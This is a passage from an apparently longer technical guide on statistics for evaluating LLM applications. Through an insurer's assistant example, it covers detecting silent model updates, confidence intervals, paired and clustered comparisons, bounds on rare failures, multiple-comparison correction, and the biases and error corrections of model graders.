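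*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 API endpoints (points of access to a model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers would not give details when asked, but one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

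The method needs the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which only some endpoints provide, so the rate of 29 in 189 does not represent the whole market. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output and tests it on 131 endpoints. Neither method shows whether a change made the answers better or worse.

*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using. The insurer's report should therefore give the exact model version and the test dates. Repeated runs also help detect changes. If a fixed set of questions has always scored between 84% and 87% and suddenly scores 78%, something has probably changed, whereas a fall from 86% to 84% could be ordinary variation.

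### Which variations to report, and when to tailor the wording

The most useful variations to test are those that users will produce. For the insurer, these include spelling mistakes, short phrases, long stories and the phrasing of people writing in a second language. Examples should preferably come from real messages. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites evidence that even strong models can do much worse with some wordings and that the worst wording is often hard to predict, so the insurer shouldn't rely on guessing which wording to test.

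The report should give the accuracy for each wording, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording, and the number of wordings and runs. It should list the results of repeated runs of the same wording separately. The Princeton University researchers also want evaluators to report how much results vary between runs on each task, and to stop presenting a single run as proof of a reliable ability. The insurer doesn't have to vary its system prompt in the same way, because customers cannot change it, but a benchmark's template should be varied because another tester could reasonably have chosen a different one. When the input is a single sentence, Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend also reporting results with the instruction in at least one other position.

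Tailoring the prompt to each model makes scores harder to compare, but it is a fair way to test how well each model could work in a product, because a developer would adjust the prompt anyway. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) proposes choosing prompts for stability as well as accuracy, which would suit the insurer.

Testers should do the same amount of tailoring for each model, using questions that are not in the final test. The insurer could try ten system prompts per model on 100 practice questions, then run each model's best prompt on the 400 test questions. Also publishing the scores with a common prompt would show how much the tailoring helped. Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on MMLU did not meet this standard because only Gemini Ultra's score came from the elaborate prompting method. Testers should also tailor only the parts of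 the prompt that the insurer controls. If they tidy up customers' questions to suit a model, the score won't reflect what customers will get unless the finished assistant does the same.

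## How uncertain a score is

Version A of the insurer's assistant answered 85% of 400 questions correctly, but another 400 questions would have given a slightly different score. A confidence interval shows how large such differences are likely to be. Testers first have to decide what true value they want to estimate, and then compute the interval so that, over many repeated tests, 95% of the intervals would contain that value.

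### These questions or all questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions like them. The same percentage can estimate either, but with different uncertainty. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the system's answers vary between runs. Generalized accuracy is uncertain both for that reason and because the testers could have picked other questions.

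In its five runs with unchanged wording, version A got 320 of the 400 questions right every time. Suppose it got another 40 wrong every time, 20 right in three of the five runs, and the remaining 20 right in two. That makes 1,700 right answers out of 2,000, or 85%.

| Interval for version A | Variation it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Between runs of the same question | 85% ± 0.8 points |
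| Generalized accuracy | Between questions, and between runs | 85% ± 3.2 points |
| All answers pooled | Treats 2,000 answers as 2,000 separate questions | 85% ± 1.6 points |

The pooled interval, which uses every answer, is twice as wide as it should be for benchmark accuracy and half as wide as it should be for generalized accuracy. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found errors of almost exactly this size when they ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. For a typical model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

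*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) treats the fixed set of questions as the right target for reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. The wider population is the right target when the questions stand in for a larger set of tasks. The insurer's customers will ask questions outside the fixed set, so its release decision depends on generalized accuracy.

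Benchmark accuracy is still useful for noticing that a supplier has changed the model, since a single run of version A should usually score within 1.7 points of its long-run average on these 400 questions. Testers can also save money by estimating benchmark accuracy from only part of a large benchmark. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, used earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions, and needed up to five times fewer than random selection for an equally narrow interval.

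IMDA recommends confidence intervals in its advice on comparing several runs, and associates narrow ones with "more trustworthy performance". That could mislead a reader if the tester computes the interval from the runs alone, because an assistant that gave the same wrong answers every time would have an extremely narrow interval.

### The standard error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for generalized accuracy. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error in the score, is:

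Standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For version A's first run, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 400), or 1.8 points, so the interval is 85% ± 3.5 points. For version B it is 88% ± 3.2 points, or 84.8% to 91.2%. B's score is above the insurer's 85% threshold, but its true accuracy could still be just below it.

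Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under every score, along with the number of questions. This takes almost no extra work, but *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the research, reports uneven adoption of such methods.

### More runs or more questions

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the interval. Repeating the same questions helps less, because it reduces only the part of the error that comes from the system's varying answers. In Miller's notation, with *n* questions and *K* runs of each:

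Variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within questions ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Miller gives an example in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited repetition cuts it by two-thirds. But Zhou and colleagues measured a smaller benefit, because models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repetition to average out. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. These measurements come from one programming benchmark at a fairly low temperature, and repetition would probably help more at a higher one.

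The insurer's case is similar. Version A's interval is ±3.5 points with one run and ±3.2 with five, and no number of runs could bring it below ±3.1. Asking 2,000 different questions once each would give ±1.6. But new questions also cost more than new runs. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs from the two variances and the two costs:

Best number of runs = √((variance within ÷ variance between) × (cost of a question ÷ cost of a run))

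In version A's results, the first ratio is about 0.31. If the insurer pays $10 to write and check a question and 10 cents to run and grade it once, the formula gives between five and six runs. Two or three runs are enough to estimate how much the answers vary, which is the main reason Zhou and colleagues give for repeating a test.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this variation, unless the tester wants to study the system at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. At temperature zero, it correctly answers only the questions where that chance was above 50%. The answers no longer vary between runs, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the same questions cannot reduce it.

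### Whether version B is better than version A

The intervals for the two versions overlap, but this is a poor way to compare them because both versions answered the same questions. A hard question tends to hurt both, and comparing them question by question removes much of that shared effect. Miller therefore recommends paired comparison. Each question gets +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if they do equally well. The tester then computes the average of these numbers and its standard error:

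Standard error = √(variance of the differences ÷ number of questions)

Versions A and B both answered the same 320 of the insurer's 400 questions correctly. Only A was right on another 20 and only B on another 32, so B leads by 12 questions, or 3.0 points. The same method works for wrong answers, which are counted separately because A declined 40 questions, and a declined question is neither right nor wrong.

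| | Only A | Only B | B minus A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 20 | 32 | 3.0 points | −0.5 to 6.5 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 36 | 7.0 points | 3.8 to 10.2 |

The gain in accuracy has a margin of error of ±3.5 points, so the true change could be zero or a small loss. The increase in wrong answers is larger than its margin of ±3.2 points, so it is clearly real. A report that gave only the two accuracy scores would show the uncertain gain and omit the increase in wrong answers. Most of the interval for accuracy favours B, so the insurer should not conclude that the versions are equally accurate. But by choosing B, it would accept a near-certain increase in wrong answers for a possible increase in right ones.

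Without pairing, the interval for accuracy would have been ±4.7 points, and the insurer would have needed about 80% more questions to match the width of the paired interval. Pairing requires the result for every question, which is another reason to publish more than totals. Pairing would also improve the insurer's threshold, because the 85% that telephone staff scored is itself an estimate. The insurer should give the staff and the assistant the same questions and compare their results on each one.

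### Questions written from the same document

These calculations assume that the assistant passes or fails each question independently of the others. Suppose the insurer wrote its 400 questions from 80 documents, five from each. If the search component cannot find one of the documents, the assistant may fail all five questions about it. Because those failures share a cause, they are closer to one independent failure than to five.

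Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error. For every pair of questions from the same document, the tester multiplies the two scores' differences from the average. The product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below it. The tester adds up these products, counting each pair twice, and divides the sum by the square of the total number of questions. Adding the result to the square of the ordinary standard error gives the square of the clustered standard error.

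When all groups are the same size, a simpler formula shows roughly how much wider the interval becomes:

Widening = √(1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of questions per document and *ρ* is the correlation between results for questions from the same document. With five questions per document and a correlation of 0.2, the interval widens by a factor of √1.8, or about 1.34, and the 400 questions give about as much precision as 222 independent ones. If the differences between A and B have this correlation, B's gain in accuracy becomes 3.0 ± 4.7 points, and its increase in wrong answers becomes 7.0 ± 4.3 points, which is still clearly above zero.

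The effect can be much larger or smaller. When Miller recomputed standard errors for Anthropic's models, they grew by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on mathematics problems made by changing the details in a set of templates. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Programming tasks from the same code repository had much less in common, with a typical correlation of 0.034. The insurer should therefore estimate the correlation from its own results instead of assuming 0.2.

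The correlation within a source is difficult to estimate when a test has only a few sources. Qiu computed intervals by resampling whole templates or repositories, a common way to allow for grouping. With ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time, and with a single code repository they never did, because differences between sources cannot be measured from one source. Qiu therefore takes the correlation from earlier tests. For programming tasks spread over at least two repositories, the results of ten earlier systems predicted the median increase in spread for other systems to within 3%. On the mathematics problems, the simple widening formula underestimated the increase by 13% to 21% because it does not account for how the test sampled from a limited pool of templates.

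A language model can easily write 50 test questions from one policy clause. These look like a large test but may provide little more information than a handful would.

### How many questions a comparison needs

A tester can work out in advance whether a test is large enough to find the difference that matters. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Miller's formula is then:

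Questions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences ÷ (difference to detect)²

In Miller's example, the variance is 1/9 and the difference is 3 points, so the test needs 969 questions. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. The variance of the differences between the insurer's two versions is 0.129, so the insurer would need about 1,130 independent questions to detect a 3-point gain in accuracy. With five questions per document and a correlation of 0.2, it would need about 2,030.

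With only 400 independent questions, the test had a 39% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points, so an inconclusive result was likely even if B is that much better. The smallest gain it could reliably detect was about 5 points. Whether to pay for 700 more questions depends on what the insurer would do with the result. If it has already rejected B because of the wrong answers, a more precise estimate of B's accuracy would be little use.

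The formula also shows when repeated runs are worthwhile. In another of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions, and model answers vary a lot between runs. Going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

### Small tests and perfect scores

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that many specialised tests are too small for this approximation, though they do not dispute the method for tests with thousands of questions.

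The clearest failure is a perfect score. If the assistant gets 50 out of 50 right, the formula multiplies by 1 − 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Nobody should be that certain after 50 questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend an interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For a score *p* on *n* questions, with *z* = 1.96, its ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

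For 50 out of 50, this gives 93% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives almost the same range.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, knowing the true accuracy in each, to measure how often each method fails. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Intervals from Wilson's method and the Bayesian method contained it close to 95% of the time, even in smaller tests. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test's own results, also produced intervals that were too narrow. For small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

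The simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same even spread that those methods assume. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones. The error at 100 questions is fairly small, equivalent to using 1.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. But there is little reason to accept it, since standard software can compute Wilson's interval in one line of code.

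The choice of formula hardly affects the insurer's main result. Wilson's interval for version B is 84.4% to 90.8%, and the normal formula's is 84.8% to 91.2%. The choice matters more for the 50 flood questions, on which B scored 74%. The normal interval there is 62% to 86%, and Wilson's is 60% to 84%. Both are wide, so the insurer knows only that B gets between one in seven and two in five flood questions wrong.

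### A statistical model of the questions

Keller and colleagues propose a different way to estimate generalized accuracy. Instead of averaging the scores directly, they fit a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that other fields have used for a long time. In its simplest form, each system has an ability and each question has a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of a right answer:

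ln(chance right ÷ chance wrong) = ability − difficulty

A system with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 62% chance on a harder question with a difficulty of 1.5. The statistical model assumes the difficulties are random draws from a bell curve, so it can estimate how the system would do on questions outside the test.

Keller and colleagues applied the approach to 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). According to NIST's summary, the mixed model gave similar accuracy estimates to simple averaging but narrower intervals. For benchmark accuracy, by contrast, the usual standard error gave intervals that were much too wide. Some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so readers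 may not be able to tell which model is better if a report doesn't specify which accuracy it means.

The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading tables and spotting logical fallacies. On the table task, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. A tester who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain more from extra questions on the table task and from extra runs on the fallacy task.

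Difficulty estimates can also expose faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models. The insurer's staff may be equally poor at predicting which policy questions will be hard for the assistant.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Version A got 320 questions right every time and 40 wrong every time, with few in between, so a bell curve would fit its results poorly. Some of those 40 may fail because a clause is missing from the insurer's documents, which is a fault in the application rather than a sign that the questions are very difficult. Keller and colleagues' claim of more efficient estimates applies to models that fit the data well, and their method provides some ways to check the fit. With only two versions to compare, the insurer can reasonably use Miller's formulas. *Statistical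 Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) derives Miller's paired test as a special case of a mixed model, and does the same for the clustered test under an extra assumption, so the two approaches are closely related.

### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Intervals for averages are little help with the insurer's hard gate, which forbids false assurances of flood cover. Suppose the insurer repairs the assistant and finds no false assurances in a retest. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no false assurances in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still plausible is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%.

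| Questions with no failure | Failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When a test finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. If 50 flood questions produce no false assurances, up to about one in 17 flood answers could still contain one. If customers send 10,000 messages a month and 3% concern floods, that rate would mean up to about 17 false assurances a month. The report should therefore state how many questions were asked whenever it gives an error count of zero.

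The same reasoning shows how many questions a tester needs to see at least one failure:

Questions needed = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate)

If an application fails on 0.01% of prompts, a test needs ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(0.9999), or about 92,000 prompts, to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. IMDA's *Starter Kit* wrongly gives the number as 10,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing a failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

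IMDA refers readers to the AI Verify Foundation's pilot report for details. The figure of 10,000 comes from a guest article in that report by Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, but neither the article nor the rest of the report shows how it was calculated. It may be a confusion with the number of prompts that would produce one failure on average at a failure rate of 0.01%, which is 1 ÷ 0.0001, or 10,000. A developer who relied on the figure could run 10,000 prompts, see no failures and claim 99.99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01%. At that level of confidence, the result would rule out only rates above about 0.09%.

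Even 92,000 prompts may be too few if a model generates them from a handful of templates, because the formula assumes independent prompts.

### Chance findings among many results

A report that breaks its results down by topic, customer group and wording will contain some apparent differences due to chance. Suppose the insurer compares versions A and B on 20 measures, and they are equally good on all of them. Each 95% interval for the difference between them has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding zero. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one interval does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

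Comparing many models causes the same problem, because *K* models make *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, applied the Holm correction to nine models' scores on MMLU. The correction uses each pair's p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were really equal. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest must be below 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on until a comparison fails. That comparison and all later ones count as unproven.

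*evalci* compared nine models, which form 36 pairs. It corrected for all 36 comparisons, not just the eight between neighbours in the ranking that it highlighted, because testing every pair gives 36 chances of a false finding even if only a few results are reported. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant, even with 14,042 questions. *evalci* used only total scores, and paired results for each question might have shown significant differences between more of the models.

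The insurer's finding about wrong answers remains clearly statistically significant after this kind of correction. With 20 comparisons, the strictest limit is 0.05 ÷ 20, or one in 400. If the two versions were equally likely to be the only one that was wrong, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 8 would occur about once in 40,000 tests.

The stricter limits used in correction also hide real differences. That is acceptable when a company wants to advertise an improvement, but less so when it is looking for harm to a small group of customers. If one of 20 groups appears to get worse answers, the insurer should test that group again with new questions. The difference will probably show up again if it is real, but not if it was due to chance. The insurer should also name its main comparisons before the test and report how many others it made.

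### What the interval leaves out

An interval measures the uncertainty that comes from chance in choosing questions and generating answers. It doesn't cover mistakes in the answer key or by the grader, changes the supplier makes to the model after the test, or any differences between the test questions and what customers ask.

Even a correctly calculated interval can therefore mislead. If the insurer tested version A only on polite full sentences, the interval would run from about 85% to 91% and exclude the 79% accuracy for customers who spell worst. Testing 40,000 such sentences instead of 400 would narrow the interval to ±0.3 points, so the result would look more certain while still excluding that 79%.

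Generalized accuracy therefore depends on how the tester found the questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they took the newest programming problems instead of a random sample, so their intervals for new problems depend on treating those problems as if they were one. Questions written by the insurer's staff are even less like a random sample. The insurer could draw its test questions at random from last month's customer messages, after removing personal details, and add extra flood questions that it weights separately. The interval would then describe a real population of questions, although customers may ask different things after the next big storm.

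## Whether a language model can be trusted to grade the answers

A confidence interval is calculated as if the marks were correct. Suppose a language model graded the insurer's 400 answers and marked 20 from version A and 48 from version B as wrong. Some of those answers may be acceptable, and the model may have passed others that are wrong.

### How a model grader works and what it costs

A model grader follows marking instructions to pick the better of two answers, rate one answer on a scale, or check whether an answer meets each criterion in a list called a rubric. The insurer's grader receives the relevant policy clauses and labels each answer wrong or acceptable. Refusals count as acceptable because the insurer reports them separately.

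The main argument for model graders is cost. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had five models from 2026 compare pairs of answers, at a cost of $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts. At those prices, the insurer could grade all 10,000 answers its assistant gives in a month for less than $75. Decision models, a newer kind of grader, return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text, and cost at most $0.20 per 1,000 verdicts.

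A model grader also applies the same instructions to the last answer as to the first. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts again, the five models repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on a varied set of questions. But a grader can repeat its mistakes too. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders in about 541,000 judgments. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for agreement with itself, where 1 is perfect, yet the order of the two answers being compared moved its verdicts 12.5 percentage points away from an even split.

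### Position, length and tone

Newer models are much less sensitive to the order of the answers they compare. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers, the 2026 models changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than they would have if the comparison were repeated in the same order. For two OpenAI models from 2024, the figures were 37 and 21. All eight decision models in the study still had a position bias. A tester can cancel it by asking in both orders and averaging the results. The bias does not affect the insurer's grader, which marks one answer at a time.

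The effect of length on a model's grading seems to depend on what the extra words contain. All five of the 2026 models tended to judge a better answer less favourably when it contained padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five graders favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones, but all five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight. Completeness was one of the marking criteria, so the longer answers may have deserved some of that gain.

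Tone remains a problem. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and tone also swayed the 2026 language models. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, which would justify a lower mark. The insurer should still check how its grader marks an apologetic answer to a customer whose house has flooded.

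### Graders that favour their own kind

Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had the same eight rank all the answers with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing ranks for the same answers is necessary because a model that ranks its own answers highly may have written the best ones. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other models also ranked it first overall, and it ranked its own answers only 0.97 places higher than they did.

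Hiding the models' names does little to keep graders from favoring their own answers, since revealing the names changed the average by less than a tenth of a place. The graders probably respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. The doctors' review of the answers is incomplete, so the study shows that graders disagree in ways that favor their own answers, but not which grader is right.

A model can still favour its own answers when it grades against yes-or-no criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test. On the code tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, although it judged 97% of all cases correctly. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference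 shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among graders from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

A grader can also share the tested system's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same provider, because a grader that makes the same mistake marks it as correct. Choosing a grader from another provider helps only partly. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that on the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, language models from three other companies gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unstated habits of the human markers, which no model had access to. The insurer can reduce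 the risk by giving its grader the policy clause, so that the grader relies less on what it learned about insurance in training.

### How grading errors change the result

To measure the grader's mistakes, claims experts mark a sample of answers without seeing its verdicts. They find 50 wrong answers, of which the grader caught 40, and 500 acceptable ones, of which it flagged 10. Its sensitivity, the share of wrong answers it catches, is 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 2%. These rates link the observed error rate to the true one:

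Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

True rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the grader flagged as wrong | 20 (5%) | 48 (12%) |
| Expected false alarms among them | 8 | 7 |
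| Wrong answers it probably missed | 3 | 10 |
| Corrected error rate | 3.8% | 12.8% |

The correction lowers version A's error rate because A gives few wrong answers for the grader to miss and many acceptable ones for it to flag. It raises version B's rate because the missed errors outnumber the false alarms. With this grader, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true error rate of about 9%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that, in general, an imperfect grader makes good systems look worse and bad ones look better. After the correction, version B gives more than three times as many wrong answers as A, compared with 2.4 times before.

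The sample must include answers that the grader passed. Meyer and colleagues rechecked only the claims their grader had marked as contradicted, so they could find false alarms but not errors the grader had missed.

### How far to trust the correction

Fifty wrong answers are a small sample, so the grader's sensitivity could be from about 67% to 89%. At 67%, the correction gives version B an error rate of 15.4%, and at 89% it gives 11.5%. Version A's error rate changes less, from 4.6% to 3.5%. It depends more on the false-alarm rate, which could be between about 1.1% and 3.6%. Varying only the false-alarm rate over that range puts A's error rate between just under 2% and about 5%.

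Lee and colleagues provide a formula that combines these uncertainties with the sampling error from the 400 questions. It gives 95% intervals of roughly 1% to 8% for version A and 9% to 18% for version B, about 50% wider than intervals that ignore the grader's mistakes. They also show how to divide the human checking between acceptable and wrong answers to get the narrowest interval. For version A, the insurer would narrow the interval more by checking extra acceptable answers than by checking extra wrong ones.

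All of this assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison can favor the wrong model when it isn't. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw marks from one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

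The correction made things worse because it divides by sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. For this grader, that difference was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. The insurer's difference is 0.78, which makes the correction much safer. The gap between the insurer's two versions would be entirely due to grader error only if the grader flagged about 9% of B's acceptable answers instead of 2%. The experts should still check both versions separately, since B's style may lead the grader to flag more of its acceptable answers.

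### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from the machine's average on a large set of answers and adjusts it by the average difference between human and machine grades on a small one:

Estimate = machine rate on the large set + (human rate − machine rate on the small set)

Suppose the grader checks 4,000 of version B's answers to customers and marks 11% as wrong. Experts check another 400, drawn at random from the same messages, and mark 50 as wrong (12.5%). The grader marks 48 of those 400 as wrong (12%), catching 40 of the experts' 50 and adding 8 false alarms. The estimated error rate is 11% + (12.5% − 12%) = 11.5%, with a margin of about ±2.3 points. The experts' marks alone would give 12.5% ± 3.2 points, and the experts would have to check about 800 answers to get the same ±2.3 points.

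A refined version called PPI++ also chooses how much weight to give the machine:

Estimate = human rate + *λ* × (machine rate on the large set − machine rate on the small set)

With *λ* = 1 this is the same as the first formula, and with *λ* = 0 it leaves out the machine's grades. The best weight in the example is about 0.73, which gives 11.8% ± 2.1 points. If the grader is poor, the best weight falls towards zero, so its grades have little effect on the estimate. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ ranked the right model first but overestimated its lead, at about 15 points.

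The method needs new human marks for every version, and the human-marked answers must be a random sample of the answers under test. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the true error rate differs between the human-marked answers and the answers under test. The 1978 correction does not, as long as the grader's own error rates stay the same. For example, if the experts had deliberately searched for 50 wrong answers, they could use the 1978 correction but not this method.

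Human marks alone sometimes give a better estimate than human marks combined with machine grades. Lee and colleagues compared the 1978 correction with estimating the error rate directly from the same human marks. Even with unlimited machine grades, a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers has to be right at least 85% of the time before it helps. None of the seven graders they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met their condition for the correction to help. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people only 68% of the time on about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbots. It proposes predicting where the grader and people will agree and using machine grades only there. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where earlier votes determine which models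 people compare next.

### When the human graders disagree

These corrections treat the human mark as the truth, but people often disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch compared each human rater with the rounded average of the others. The rater matched that average 51% of the time on learners' essays and 73% on one set of dialogue replies. A grader that matches the human label 70% of the time could therefore be poor on one task and about as good as a person on another.

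Raw agreement can also flatter a grader when one verdict is common. The insurer's grader agreed with the experts on 530 of 550 answers, or 96%, but a grader that approved everything would have scored 91%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0.78 for the insurer's grader and zero for the one that approves everything. Norman and colleagues want kappa to be the main figure reported, and report that 85% agreement on one popular benchmark corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance does not explain the whole drop, because with three equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining drop is probably because their percentages left out comparisons that people had called ties.

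The insurer should have two experts mark each answer separately and record their disagreements before a third settles them. Suppose they disagree on 33 of the 550 answers, for example over whether "a month" is an acceptable version of "30 days", and 12 of the grader's 20 mistakes are among those 33. The grader is then wrong on 36% of the disputed answers but only 1.5% of the other 517. A single agreement rate would not show that the insurer's main problem is an unclear marking rule. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise report unanimous and split cases separately.

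### What to disclose about the grader

In its July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES, the international evaluation network, asks evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias and calibration. It also suggests using several graders or rubrics, measuring their agreement and applying prediction-powered inference. It asks evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate, because automation can favour qualities that are easy for a machine to score over the ones that matter. The guidance gives no minimum size for the human sample or minimum level of agreement, so readers have to judge from the report whether each is adequate.

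The insurer's report should give the grader's model, version and instructions, and say whether the same company made the model inside the assistant. It should also explain who checked the sample, how they chose the answers and whether they saw the grader's verdicts before judging the answers themselves. The counts, 40 of 50 and 10 of 500, are more useful than an agreement rate because readers can redo the correction with them. Fiedler also asks evaluators to say whether they corrected the scores, whether they used the same error rates for every system, and which sources of random variation the intervals cover.

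The report should also break down agreement by type of answer and by customer group. A grader that is reliable on answers about office hours may not be reliable on answers about flood exclusions. Differences between customer groups can also mislead. Suppose the assistant gives wrong answers to 5% of customers in each of two groups, and the grader's sensitivity is 80% for both. If its false-alarm rate is 2% for one group and 6% for the other, perhaps because the second group's conversations are in another language, the observed error rates would be 5.9% and 9.7%, and the report would show a bias that the assistant does not have.

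## How developers and regulators use the reports

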